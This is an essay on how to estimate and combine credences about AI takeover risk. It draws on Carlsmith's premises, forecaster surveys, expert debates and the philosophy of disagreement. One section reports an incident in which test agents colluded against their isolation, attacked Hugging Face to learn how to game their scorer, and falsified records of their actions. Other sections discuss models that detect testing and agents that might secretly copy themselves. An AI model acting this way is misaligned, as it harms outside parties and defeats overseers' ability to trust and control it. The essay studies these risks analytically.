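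One of the better studies suggests that forecasting accuracy depends a lot on the subject. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright had a panel grade the list in 2002, and the panel judged that fewer than half had arrived in time, but that about 80% of those in computers and communications had. This is mildly encouraging for people who forecast AI by extending trends in computing. It doesn't help much with predicting whether AI will seek power, because that prediction doesn't come from extending a computing trend.

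A more recent forecast shows how one wrong input can ruin a careful model. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated when transformative AI would arrive by comparing the computing power it might need with that of biological brains. According to a later assessment by Alexander, quoted in a comment on the LessWrong version of the AI 2027 grading, Cotra was close on the price of computing power and on how much companies would spend. But she assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, and Alexander puts the real rate at 200%. Over five years, efficiency would grow 3.7-fold at Cotra's rate and 243-fold at Alexander's.

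Cotra's figure came mainly from a study of AlexNet, an older image-recognition system. Progress on that easy task was a poor guide to progress on the hardest ones, so the evidence did not transfer even within AI research. Cotra had said that this figure was the input she was least sure of. She later finished third of the 421 people in the AI Digest survey, so she is good at short-range questions about AI.

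### Predictions about how AI systems would behave

Some speculative claims about how AI systems behave can now be partly tested. AI safety researchers had argued for years that a system trained to get a high score would look for ways to get one without doing the task. *AI 2027* applied this argument to the models of late 2025. It predicted that they would often flatter researchers, and that in a few artificial demonstrations they would try to get better ratings by hiding evidence that they had failed a task. It also predicted that incidents in real use would no longer be as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024.

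In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents, and had unintentionally given some of them impossible tasks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models and data, even though they recognised that this was outside the scope of their tasks. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions.

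The prediction that models would hide evidence to get better ratings was right, but the scenario had this happening in a few rigged demonstrations. What happened was much larger and harmed an outside company. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra, one of the investigators, lists five things she had got wrong beforehand. For example, she had expected that a few agents had escaped separately and that they wanted to steal the answers. The researchers were right about the general mechanism but underestimated how far it could go by mid-2026.

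The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, which were so long that they had to use unreliable AI agents to analyse most of them. About 7% of the transcripts contained some falsified actions. All the falsification they found was small in scale, but more extensive falsification might have been harder to detect.

The incident shows that AI agents can cheat on a large scale and break rules to do it. How much it should change the minister's 40% credence that capable systems will seek power depends on how much more likely the incident was if they will than if they won't. A commenter on Cotra's post suggested that the agents may just have been trying very hard to complete the task, and that secret communication and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do it. Someone who holds that view would also have expected cheating like this. Suppose the minister thinks such an incident had a 60%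 chance of happening by now if capable systems will seek power for ends of their own, and a 50% chance if they will do anything for a high score but have no further goals. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 1.2, so her credence rises only from 40% to about 44%.

She should change her view more if she had given much credence to an account that the incident nearly rules out. Suppose she had also thought there was a 30% chance that trained systems would keep to their authorised tasks.

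| Account of capable AI systems | Credence before | Chance of such an incident | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| They seek power for ends of their own | 40% | 60% | 60.6% |
| They do anything for a high score, but want nothing beyond it | 30% | 50% | 37.9% |
| They keep to their authorised tasks | 30% | 2% | 1.5% |

Her credence in power-seeking now rises to about 61%, because the probability lost by the third account is divided between the other two. The ratio between those two has still changed only by a factor of 1.2. If earlier cases of cheating had already reduced the third account to 5%, with 55% on the second, the incident would have moved her from 40% to about 47%. So two people can reasonably react very differently to the same METR report. Both should change their credences less if they doubt that the models of 2026 are a good guide to much more capable ones.

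Other details of the incident distinguish between the accounts better than the cheating does. Cotra reports that some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, which is surprising if each agent was pursuing only its own high score. It is less surprising if they had learned from human writing how team members behave, or if their own tasks were impossible anyway. But the agents concentrated on fooling an automated scorer and made little effort to hide from people, which a system planning to take power would have had a strong reason to do. If the first detail has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of power-seeking and the second a ratio of one half, they cancel out.

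Cotra thinks the incident was more than halfway from the cheating that people knew about six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She thinks that within another six months agents will probably be able to keep copies of themselves running secretly inside an AI company. That forecast has a date, but it would be easier to score if she had predicted that agents would do this, rather than that they would be able to.

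Experiments could help distinguish between the accounts sooner. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent investigators to study the causes of such incidents, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. Researchers could, for instance, give the same models work with no score attached. Suppose a model that seeks power would still break out half the time, and one that pursues only its score would do so 5% of the time. If the model broke out, the minister's credence would rise from 47% to about 90%, and if it didn't, her credence would fall to about 31%.

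That calculation assumes the models can't tell they are in an experiment. Anthropic and OpenAI have both reported models that remark, while reasoning, that they are probably being tested. If a power-seeking model recognised the experiment and therefore behaved well 90% of the time, good behaviour would lower the minister's credence only from 47% to about 45%.

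## Why researchers give the same step different credences

The minister gave a 40% chance to the step at which capable AI systems want power. People who have studied a similar step in detail have given it chances from 0.1% to 75%. They had read the same report and answered the same questions, so their answers show where they disagree more clearly than a list of overall probabilities would.

### Which premises carry the gap

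Carlsmith's report sets out six premises about power-seeking AI by 2070. Open Philanthropy published twelve reviews of it, most of which give a probability for each premise. Open Philanthropy also paid Good Judgment, a forecasting company, to ask 21 superforecasters the same questions. They answered alone, then challenged each other's answers on a shared platform, and gave their final figures in May 2023. Carlsmith discusses the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023).

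The table compares his figures with the superforecasters' medians and the answers of three reviewers: Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, and the philosophers David Wallace and David Thorstad.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Kokotajlo | Wallace | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible by 2070 | 65% | 80% | 77% | 10% | 75% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 90% | 80% | 20% |
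| 3. Hard to make safe | 40% | 58% | 75% | 30% | 0.1% |
| 4. $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 90% | 95% | 30% |
| 5. Humanity disempowered | 40% | 5% | 95% | 75% | 0.5% |
| 6. An existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 98% | no answer | 98% |
| Overall, as stated | 5% | 1% | 65% | 2% | 0.00002% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises. Their figures give a 42% chance that all three hold, twice his 21%. But his figures for the last three multiply to 25%, and theirs to 0.5%. The largest difference is on premise 5, where his figure is eight times theirs. (All six of their medians multiply to 0.2%, while their direct answer to the overall question was 1%. A product of medians needn't equal the median of each person's own product.)

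Kokotajlo and Thorstad nearly agree about when such systems will be possible and whether losing control to them would be a catastrophe. Yet the totals they get by multiplying their credences in the premises differ by a factor of about two million. Premise 3 accounts for a factor of 750, premise 5 for a factor of 190, and premises 2 and 4 together for only about 13.

Wallace's overall probability is only 2%, mainly because he doubts that anyone will be able to build these systems by 2070. If someone can, his figures imply a 17% chance that the systems disempower humanity, twice what Carlsmith's figures imply. A list of overall probabilities would group Wallace with the optimists, when he actually expects the danger to arrive late.

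Many of the reviewers' comments on the later premises are about whether people would notice dangerous failures and correct them in time. Kokotajlo thought the world could fail to get a useful warning in many ways. Soares thought few systems would be both capable of enormous damage and weak enough to stop, and that people would respond badly to any warning they got. An anonymous software engineer expected warnings and feedback to prevent most large failures, and so gave premise 4 a probability of only 10%. Leopold Aschenbrenner thought correction would be fairly easy unless AI improved very suddenly or many systems kept up a shared deception for a long time.

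All these people answered before AI agents broke into a real company to fool a scorer, and some would probably give different figures now.

### What familiarity with AI safety can explain

The reviewers knew the arguments well, but many AI researchers don't. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at a large machine learning conference, and 111 took part in the survey. They rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale, and said how well they knew four terms from AI safety and four from machine learning.

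Field found two clusters of belief. People in one see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can turn off any that misbehave, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People in the other see AI as an uncontrollable agent and expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

The clusters overlap a good deal. Some 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people overstate those risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% agreed with both statements, which do not contradict each other. Field linked two answers whenever their correlation was at least 0.25, and at 0.25, one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Respondents may therefore fall along a range of opinion rather than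 into two separate groups.

Safety researchers and academics differed little on whether advanced systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control, with average ratings of 3.71 and 3.35. They differed much more on whether we can always turn off a system that behaves badly, averaging 1.29 and 2.93. Similarly, the superforecasters' answers were close to Carlsmith's or higher on whether AI will be hard to make safe, but far lower on whether it would defeat us. However, the safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one seventh, so they probably come from only seven people.

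The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with AI safety. Of the whole sample, 63% knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. (In the paper's abstract, the share who had heard of it is only 21%, which doesn't fit the 63% figure.) But 43% knew equally little about empirical risk minimisation, a basic idea in the theory of machine learning, so some of this ignorance is due to specialisation.

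Field suggests that communication about AI safety should begin by explaining its concepts. That would reduce disagreement if learning the concepts makes people worried. But people who are already worried may be more likely to learn the concepts, or people may pick up both the worry and the vocabulary from the same friends and employers. Most specialists in the philosophy of religion believe in God and most other philosophers don't, but few people would attribute this difference to the other philosophers being unaware of the ontological argument.

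To separate these explanations, someone could teach the concepts to a random half of a large sample and see whether their concern rose. Field did something similar by randomly giving each respondent one of four short passages, but fewer than 30 people got each passage, which is too few to detect anything but a large change.

The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report put the overall risk at 1%, even though their job was to assess a long and careful explanation of the concepts. This is some evidence that the concepts don't persuade everyone. The 2022 forecasting tournament is weaker evidence, since one participant commented on *Superforecasting the premises* that hardly any arguing took place, at least in their own subgroup.

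### Looking for the cruxes

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a debate that the Forecasting Research Institute organised in April and May 2023 between 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI over the next century. Half were concerned domain experts, and half were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Neither group moved far towards the other's view.

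The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their view of a larger one. For each possible crux, they estimated how likely each answer was and how high they would then put the risk. For example, a worried forecaster might see a 30% chance that a test in 2030 will reveal some dangerous ability. She would raise her estimate of the risk from 20% to 34% if it did, and lower it to 14% if it didn't. A sceptic might see a 10% chance, and would raise his estimate from 0.12% to 0.3% if the test revealed the ability, and lower it to 0.1% if it didn't.

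If the test reveals the ability, the gap between the two forecasters grows to about 34 points, and if it doesn't, the gap shrinks to about 14. The worried forecaster, who gives the test a 30% chance of revealing the ability, expects the gap to stay at about 20 points on average. The sceptic, who gives it a 10% chance, expects the gap to shrink to 16. If they had given it the same chance, neither would have expected the test to bring them closer. So we can expect a near-term question to settle a dispute only if the two sides predict different answers and think the answer matters.

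Few of the real questions did both. The Forecasting Research Institute found that one of the best would be expected to close about 1 point of the 20-point gap. Either the two groups expected much the same events by 2030, or they thought those events would provide little evidence about 2100. The study later appeared in a peer-reviewed journal as Rosenberg's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025). It had only 22 participants, and the organisers chose some of them for their strong views, so it can't show how common either view is.

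The groups were much closer on a broader question, which was whether AI would do severe harm to humanity within the next thousand years. Severe harm included outcomes such as a large fall in population or very low well-being, as well as extinction. The sceptics gave this a 30% chance and the concerned group 40%. The concerned group's figure was about 170 times the sceptics' on the narrow question, but only 1.3 times on the broad one. We can't tell how much of the change comes from the longer period and how much from the wider range of harms. Still, many of the sceptics evidently thought AI could do serious harm, even though they doubted that it would destroy us this century.

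### Priors and burdens of proof

These differences may arise because people start from different priors. The odds implied by 20% are about 200 times those implied by 0.12%. If both groups agreed on the likelihood ratio of all new evidence, their odds would always differ by that factor. Their credences could still converge with enough evidence, but a combined ratio of 1,000 would leave them at 99.6% and 55%.

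A prior based on history fits the superforecasters' answers better than a general tendency to expect things to go well, which would have lowered their figures for the first three premises too. No technology has ever permanently disempowered humanity, and societies usually respond to very expensive disasters. Someone who starts from that record would give lower figures for premises 4 and 5, but not for the others. This prior wouldn't explain Thorstad's 0.1% for premise 3.

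People may also disagree about who has the burden of proof, meaning who has to provide an argument and what everyone should assume until they do. In a criminal trial, a juror can think the defendant is 70% likely to be guilty and still vote to acquit, because a conviction requires more certainty than that. The burden affects her verdict without changing her credence. The minister could put the risk at 4% and still require companies to show that their systems are safe.

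Credences diverge when researchers let the burden of proof set them. Thorstad wanted a more positive argument for instrumental convergence, and without one he gave premise 3 almost no chance. Lifland and Soares, by contrast, thought it more natural to ask what would have to go right for humanity to survive, and Soares gave a 95% chance that alignment would be difficult. They differ in the credence they fall back on if an argument is unsound, so people who agree on how likely the argument is to be sound can still reach very different overall credences.

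Rob Bensinger, who works with Yudkowsky and Soares at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks many machine learning researchers misunderstand what it means to be conservative. In an example he borrows from Yudkowsky, someone making a conservative forecast of a bridge's toll revenue assumes half the expected traffic, while a conservative engineer assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. Bensinger says that researchers act like the forecaster, predicting modest effects from AI because that sounds sober, when they are in the engineer's position.

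Bensinger describes three other habits that he thinks keep researchers too calm. They wait for an unmistakable alarm, though any warning will be open to dispute. They treat advanced AI as similar to familiar systems without defending the comparison. They think about extinction abstractly, as if it were fiction, instead of imagining the deaths of people they know. In a 2022 survey, 48% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction, and he finds this hard to reconcile with how little the field talks about it.

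A commenter replied that many of these researchers may have no stable probability. They distrust abstract arguments without direct evidence, so they don't take extinction seriously as a possible outcome, and their survey answers mean very little. The commenter added that only about 17% of the people contacted had answered the survey, so the sample may not be typical.

Bensinger's list is one-sided, because every item explains why other people's estimates are too low. A sceptic could write a similar list of reasons why estimates are too high, such as that people treat an alarming possibility as a forecast or spend all their time with others who are worried. Anchoring on familiar systems also doesn't explain the superforecasters' low estimates of risk, since they gave an 80% chance that strategic, planning AI systems would be possible by 2070.

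### Different readings of a premise

Some apparent disagreement comes from people answering different questions. One superforecaster gave two sets of answers to Carlsmith's survey because the forecasts depended on what "strategic awareness" meant. The superforecasters as a group also put the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070 at 40% and the chance of Carlsmith's APS systems by then at 80%. These forecasts are consistent because the definitions differ, but Carlsmith wasn't sure the difference justified so large a gap.

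Researchers with identical evidence can give the same step different credences because they interpret the question differently. In CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, Lohn illustrates this with a six-sided die that has three hidden sides. One visible side has a star, and any of the hidden sides might have one too. A reasonable answer is 1/6 if the question is how confident to be that a star will come up, and 4/6 if the question is whether a star could come up. A researcher asked for the "risk" of a takeover could easily interpret the question either way.

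Premise 6 is partly a question about values. Aschenbrenner gave it 50% because he thought uncorrected systems might have values only slightly different from ours, or better ones. Christian Tarsney, another philosopher among the reviewers, gave it 80%, partly because it might turn out that people should have given the systems power anyway. Carlsmith thinks this premise is largely philosophical, so he sees less reason to defer to forecasters about it. But even if the superforecasters had given it his 95%, the product of their medians would have risen only from 0.2% to 0.5%, leaving most of the gap.

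### Trusting theory

The remaining explanation is that people differ in how much they trust particular kinds of reasoning. Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued about this in a series of written conversations in late 2021.

Yudkowsky argued, roughly, that any AI powerful enough to change the world must be good at predicting the results of its actions, anticipating obstacles and finding ways around them. He calls this consequentialist reasoning. Training selects for systems that can do it but does little to determine their goals, and most goals are easier to achieve if the system survives and gains power. He therefore expected a catastrophe by default.

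Ngo asked what the theory of consequentialism had successfully predicted in advance. Yudkowsky thought it was a mistake to ask this idea for impressive predictions. Astronomers used Newton's theory of gravity to find Neptune, but probability theory is a tool for organizing what we know, so we don't expect it to lead to discoveries like that. He compared Ngo's request to asking Newton to prove the worth of calculus by producing a valuable object with it. He thought the right question was how we know that real systems will end up close to the abstraction.

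Ngo answered that he first had to know whether the abstraction made sense. He compared it to George Soros's theory of reflexivity, an account of how investors' beliefs affect markets. If Soros said his theory predicted something, Ngo couldn't check, because the theory is too loosely defined for anyone else to work out what it predicts. He wanted advance predictions because they help "distinguish crisp abstractions from evocative metaphors". He agreed that calculus doesn't need this test, since everyone can see how to apply it to a planet. He put the theory of evolution somewhere in between, and thought people had to be careful when applying it to things like culture.

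Yudkowsky is right that some useful ideas make no predictions by themselves. But the claim that companies will train systems that plan this way is empirical, and he agrees that we need a reason to think the systems will resemble the abstraction. A correct prediction made in advance would be one such reason, if people who reject the theory would have predicted something else. The cheating agents of July 2026 fit the theory, but they also fit the rival account that agents will do anything for a high score and want nothing more.

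Researchers can give very different credences just because they trust a theory to different degrees. If the theory implies a 95% risk and the fallback estimate is 20%, someone who is 95% confident in the theory puts the risk at 91%, and someone who is 40% confident in it puts the risk at 50%.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised the debate, accepted that consequentialist reasoning was a major danger and that people would build systems capable of it, but he was more optimistic than Yudkowsky. He thought that imperfect precautions might keep systems safe until they were capable enough to help, that their goals might turn out well enough without much effort, and that people would agree to avoid some of the riskiest actions. So a person can accept much of the theory and still disagree about the steps that follow, as the superforecasters did with Carlsmith's argument.

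Yudkowsky thought such optimism came from describing safe AI too abstractly to notice contradictions. An optimist might picture a helpful AI designing molecular factories when asked how powerful it would be, but giving a mathematician a hint when asked how safe it would be. Readers can check an argument for this mistake by asking for one concrete example of such an AI and judging both its power and its safety. The same test applies to pessimists, who may imagine an AI clever enough to escape any control but too simple to have acquired good goals from its training.

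Another alignment researcher, Adam Shimi, thinks much of the confusion comes from people not saying which epistemic strategy, or way of producing knowledge, they are using. Scientists compare a model's predictions with the world, and engineers try a solution, see how it fails and try again. Neither strategy works in the usual way on systems that don't exist yet, so alignment researchers also borrow from philosophy and theoretical computer science. Outsiders then dismiss the results as unscientific, while some researchers run experiments on current models without asking whether the results will apply to later ones.

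Shimi's best example is about the claim that most goals lead to power-seeking. He compares it to a puzzle about the simplex algorithm, a method for solving planning problems. The algorithm is fast in practice, even though it can take an enormously long time on the worst inputs. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained this by showing that the bad inputs are so rare that a small random change to one almost always produces an easy input. Alex Turner and colleagues showed something similar for goals in certain simple mathematical environments. Some goals don't reward gaining power, but if you shuffle which outcomes a goal rewards, most of the resulting goals do.

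A critic can use the comparison to identify exactly what to dispute, which is more useful than complaining in general that the argument is speculative. Developers don't choose goals at random, so she can argue that they aim for the rare safe ones, or that the goals close to the ones they intend are mostly safe. However, Shimi was writing when researchers had much less to observe. AI agents now break rules in ways that investigators can study, so the ordinary strategies of science are more useful than they were then, at least for learning whether systems misbehave. They still can't show whether people would stop a far more capable system.

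All four explanations probably contribute, but we can't tell from these data how much each one does. The crux study's results, for instance, are what we would expect if the sceptics distrust long arguments or if they have a strong prior against extinction this century, because in either case their estimates would hardly move in response to events before 2030.

### What disagreement should do to a credence

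The minister has to decide whether other people's estimates should change her own. Philosophers call someone who is as well informed and as good at reasoning as you are an epistemic peer. On conciliatory views, you should become less confident when you find that a peer disagrees with you. Knoks (2021), in *Conciliatory Reasoning, Self-Defeat, and Abstract Argumentation*, repeats a well-known example in which two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45, and when they disagreed in the past, they were right equally often. It would be odd for either friend to remain sure of her answer.

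Gregory Lewis, who proposed the distinction between a credence "by my lights" and one "all things considered", defends a strong version of this view. He argues that your own opinion should count for no more than that of any one peer. If Adam gives 80% to a claim and Beatrice, his equal, gives it 40%, an outsider who knew nothing else would say 60%, and Lewis thinks Adam and Beatrice should too. He also points out that averaging reduces error. If ten people make independent errors of similar size, the error of their average is typically about a third of one person's, and with a hundred people it is about a tenth. (People who share their sources and friends don't make independent errors, so the real gain is smaller.)

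The blog post *Epistemic modesty* argues that conciliation can go too far. If disagreement from one equal can lower a person's confidence from 80% to 50%, the opinions of billions of others ought to overwhelm her own, and no rational person could ever reject a consensus. Conciliation also seems to undermine itself. Knoks imagines someone who believes in both conciliation and free will, and has one friend who rejects free will and another who rejects conciliation. If she follows conciliation, she should give up conciliation, but without it the first friend's doubts are no reason to give up free will. Knoks uses a formal model to argue that conciliation is consistent once we allow for degrees of confidence.

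A more practical objection is that splitting the difference can discard information. Suppose two advisers both started at 20%, and each then found a separate piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4. Each is now at 50%, and so is their average. But someone with both pieces of evidence should multiply the odds by 4 twice, which raises them from 1:4 to 4:1, or 80%. The minister can't tell from the two 50%s alone whether the advisers have separate evidence, so she has to ask them for their reasons.

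Modesty can also leave a group with fewer independent opinions to average. Suppose Adam gives 80%, and Beatrice and Charlie each privately think 40%. Beatrice averages her view with Adam's and reports 60%. If Charlie then averages both reports with his own view, he counts Adam's opinion one and a half times and gets 60%, while the average of the three private views is 53%.

The effect can be severe in larger groups. One of Lewis's commenters simulated a crowd guessing the weight of a cow, where each person announced a mixture of her own estimate and the crowd's average so far. The more people deferred, the more slowly the crowd approached the right answer, even though a good deal of deference made each person's own guess more accurate. If everyone after the first person gives 80% of the weight to the average so far, the first guess still makes up 43% of the average after a hundred people,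 compared with 1% if no one defers.

Lewis's distinction solves most of this problem. The minister can ask each adviser for the credence he reached by his own lights, before he heard the others, and average them herself. She still has to decide whom to ask. Lewis suggests finding the relevant experts, and having little confidence in any answer if they disagree. But it isn't clear who the experts on AI takeover are. Safety researchers have thought about it most, but many chose the field because they were already worried. Machine learning researchers know the systems, but many haven't studied the arguments. Superforecasters have good records on other kinds of question. Choosing between these groups could change her estimate by a factor of a hundred.

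Carlsmith lowered his estimate a little in response to the superforecasters. He didn't find their arguments very persuasive, was unsure how far to trust their numbers on long-range questions, and already knew that many thoughtful people thought the risk was lower than he did. But he accepted that their lower estimates had to make him less worried if higher ones would have made him more worried.

When superforecasters give lower estimates of AI risk than a researcher does, how far he should lower his own credence depends on how surprising that result was. Suppose he thought there was a 90% chance that they would give lower numbers than his if the danger was slight, and a 70% chance if it was serious. The likelihood ratio is 0.7 ÷ 0.9, or 0.78, which would lower a 5% credence that the danger is serious only to 3.9%. A researcher who had expected superforecasters to agree with him if the danger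 was serious should lower his credence much more.

### Combining two estimates

When the minister does combine estimates, the answer depends heavily on her method. Belrose and Pope gave roughly 0.1% to the spontaneous appearance of scheming, and Carlsmith gave scheming about 25%. Suppose two of her advisers give those figures for the catastrophe that her safety rule would prevent. The plain average is about 12.6%, well above her 5% threshold. She could instead average the log-odds, which means multiplying the two odds together and taking the square root:

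√(0.001 × 0.333) = 0.0183, which is a probability of about 1.8%

That is below the threshold, so she would reject the rule.

The plain average is right if she thinks one adviser is correct but has no idea which one. It was the right summary of Bates's simulations for the same reason. Its main weakness is that anyone can control the result by giving a high enough number.

Averaging log-odds makes more sense if both advisers are looking at the same evidence and each reading is off by a random factor that is as likely to be too high as too low. It also gives the same result whether the advisers update on new evidence before or after averaging, as long as they agree on its likelihood ratio. For example, if a new experiment has a likelihood ratio of 10 and the advisers update first, they move to 1% and 77%, and averaging their log-odds gives 15%. If they average first, they get 1.8%, and updating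 that also gives 15%.

With a plain average, it matters whether the minister averages or updates first. Updating the 12.6% average gives 59%, while averaging the advisers' updated credences gives 39%. The 59% is correct if one adviser is right and the minister doesn't know which. In that case the experiment is also evidence for the adviser who thought its result more likely, and an equal average of the updated credences ignores this.

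The weakness of averaging in log-odds is that one tiny probability can control the result. If the lower adviser says 0.0001% instead of 0.1%, the plain average hardly changes, but the average in log-odds falls from 1.8% to 0.06%. If an adviser says zero, the result is zero, whatever anyone else thinks. Since nobody can check such small probabilities against a track record, the minister should be reluctant to use this method unless she knows why the probabilities are so small.

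Neither average is right if the advisers have separate evidence. Suppose both began at 5%, then one found evidence that lowered his credence to 0.1% and the other found independent evidence that raised hers to 25%. Updating the original 5% on both pieces of evidence gives 0.6%, which is lower than either average because the reassuring evidence was much stronger than the alarming evidence.

If the minister's advisers resemble Carlsmith's reviewers, they have mostly read the same arguments and disagree about whether people would stop a dangerous system in time. Their estimates are then more like the results of two rival theories than two noisy readings, so the plain average seems better, weighted by how much the minister trusts each theory. On these figures, she should adopt the rule if she gives the more worried adviser at least a fifth of the weight.

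## Relying on one's own mind, shared frameworks and AI assistants

The minister has been treating her advisers' estimates as readings to combine, but she has to use her own judgement to combine them, and it is also fallible. A nurse can use a thermometer that she knows reads two degrees too high, because she can subtract two degrees. If she knows only that it may be off by a degree either way, she can still tell a high fever from a normal temperature. But if she has no idea how large the error might be, the reading is nearly worthless to her, however many decimal places it has. Minds, shared frameworks and AI assistants are like thermometers in this way, and people who use them to estimate AI risk rarely know how large the errors are.

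### The pilot who may be short of oxygen

Higher-order evidence is evidence about how reliable one's own reasoning is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* introduces it with a case adapted from Miriam Schoenfield. Aisha, a pilot, wonders whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She knows that her gauges and maps make one answer 99% likely, but she has to calculate which. She calculates correctly and concludes that she has enough. Then she notices that she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs people's reasoning while they still feel clear-headed. Pilots who do this kind of calculation at this altitude are right only half the time.

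Aisha's altitude has no bearing on how much fuel is in the tank, and a colleague on the ground with the same figures could ignore her altitude. Some philosophers, called steadfasters, therefore think she should stay confident in her answer. Level-splitters agree, but think she should also doubt that her evidence supports it. Many others think it would be reckless for her to head out over the ocean, so they conclude that she should become less confident.

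Suppose many pilots are in Aisha's position. If each assigns 99% probability to her answer and half of them are wrong, their average Brier score is 0.49. If each assigns 50%, it is 0.25. Pilots who always calculated correctly and assigned 99% would score 0.0001. Pilots whose minds are working do much better by staying confident, but the group as a whole does much worse, and Aisha can't tell from how she feels whether her own mind is working.

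Schoenfield and Sophie Horowitz have both argued that lowering one's confidence in response to higher-order evidence has a drawback. It predictably moves a perfect reasoner away from the truth, because her first answer was the one her evidence supported. That is a good reason for a perfect reasoner to ignore higher-order evidence, but the minister has no grounds for thinking that she is one.

Researchers who estimate AI risk may be tired or biased, or may have picked up their views from whoever they happened to meet. Someone who realises that she would have a different religion if she had grown up elsewhere arguably has a reason to doubt her beliefs. A researcher who realises that she would have a different view of AI if she had taken a job in another city is in a similar position.

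### Reading a conclusion like a thermometer

Roger White suggested in 2009 that we treat our own conclusions like a thermometer's readings. A thermometer has some propensity to read correctly, even if by a fluke it has mostly been wrong so far. A person has a similar propensity to be right about a certain kind of question. In *Respecting All The Evidence*, Sliwa and Horowitz discuss a rule that White proposed but did not defend: when someone draws a conclusion, her credence in it should equal the reliability she would have expected of herself beforehand. For example, if she thinks she is equally likely to be 90% or 60% reliable, her credence should be 75%. Philosophers call views of this kind calibrationism.

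How far the minister should trust her conclusion depends on what she concluded, as well as on how reliable her reasoning usually is. If a usually reliable thermometer reads 45°C when a nurse uses it on a cheerful child, it is probably broken. Suppose the minister gave a catastrophe a 10% chance before thinking it through, and then concludes that it will happen. If her reasoning on such questions gives the right answer 60% of the time, whichever answer is right, her conclusion has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5. It should raise her probability from 10% to about 14%, not to 60%.

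Sliwa and Horowitz object that White's rule leaves out the evidence itself. In their example, an anaesthetist, Anton, studies a patient's records and correctly concludes that dose B is right. The hospital's chef then confesses to putting mushrooms in Anton's breakfast that reduce doctors' accuracy on such questions to 60%. The chef is mistaken about the mushrooms, but Anton can't know that. Anna reads the same records, wrongly concludes that dose A is right, and hears the same confession. Under White's rule, Anton should be 60% confident in B and Anna should be 60% confident in A, and both count as fully rational, even though only Anton read the evidence correctly.

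Sliwa and Horowitz propose a different principle that requires people both to respond correctly to the original evidence and to allow for doubts about themselves. *Higher-Order Evidence and Calibrationism* defends a revised form of calibrationism. The objection seems right about who reasoned well. But Anna can't follow advice to reason like Anton, because she thinks she already does. She can still lower her confidence to 60% and ask someone who hasn't eaten the mushrooms to read the records.

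### Checking a mind with itself

To use White's rule, the minister needs a figure for her own reliability. Aisha's figure came from other pilots, whose answers someone had compared with the truth. Nobody has scored judgements about AI takeover in this way, so the minister would have to estimate her reliability using the same faculties she is trying to check.

This can go badly wrong. Suppose Aisha does ten calculations at high altitude and believes all ten answers. She then checks each answer against her own beliefs, finds that they all match, and concludes that she must be immune to hypoxia. Horowitz uses a case like this against the level-splitters. If it were rational for Aisha to remain sure of each answer, it would be hard to explain why she couldn't infer that she had got all ten right.

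People make subtler versions of this mistake without realizing it. The minister might choose an adviser because his arguments seem sensible to her, and later cite his agreement as confirmation that she is right. Or she might reread her old notes on AI, find them convincing, and decide that she has good judgement about the subject.

Other checks are less circular because the result can surprise her. She can make predictions that she will soon be able to check, though skill at those may not carry over to questions about AI takeover. She can also judge the same argument again after a month without looking at her first verdict. If the verdicts differ a lot, she knows her judgement is noisy, but they may agree only because she had the same bias both times.

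In 2009, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had disagreed about how far to trust experts' intuition, worked out together when it can be reliable. Experts need stable regularities to learn from and plenty of practice with quick, clear feedback, much like the conditions that help weather forecasters. Chess and firefighting meet these conditions, but long-range political forecasting doesn't. An experienced AI researcher may have excellent intuitions about why a program is failing but poor ones about what the world will be like in 2060.

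If the minister can't determine how reliable her reasoning is, she can still calculate how much her credence should depend on it. Suppose she starts with a 10% credence in catastrophe, and thinks her reasoning about AI takeover might be no better than a coin toss or might be right 80% of the time. If she then concludes that a catastrophe will happen, her credence should stay at 10% in the first case and rise to 31% in the second. If she gives the two cases equal weight, her expected reliability is 65% and her credence should be about 17%. To justify a credence of 90%, her reasoning would have to be right nearly 99% of the time, and she has no record that could support that.

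### Motives on both sides

People also make errors because they want a conclusion to be true. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, an essay by a neuroscientist who switched to AI alignment in 2022, reviews how large these errors are. In typical studies, people's ratings of an argument differ by about 8 to 16% depending on whether it suits them. A 2009 meta-analysis by William Hart and colleagues found that people choose nearly twice as many articles that support their view as oppose it. Intelligence and knowledge of the subject don't usually reduce the bias.

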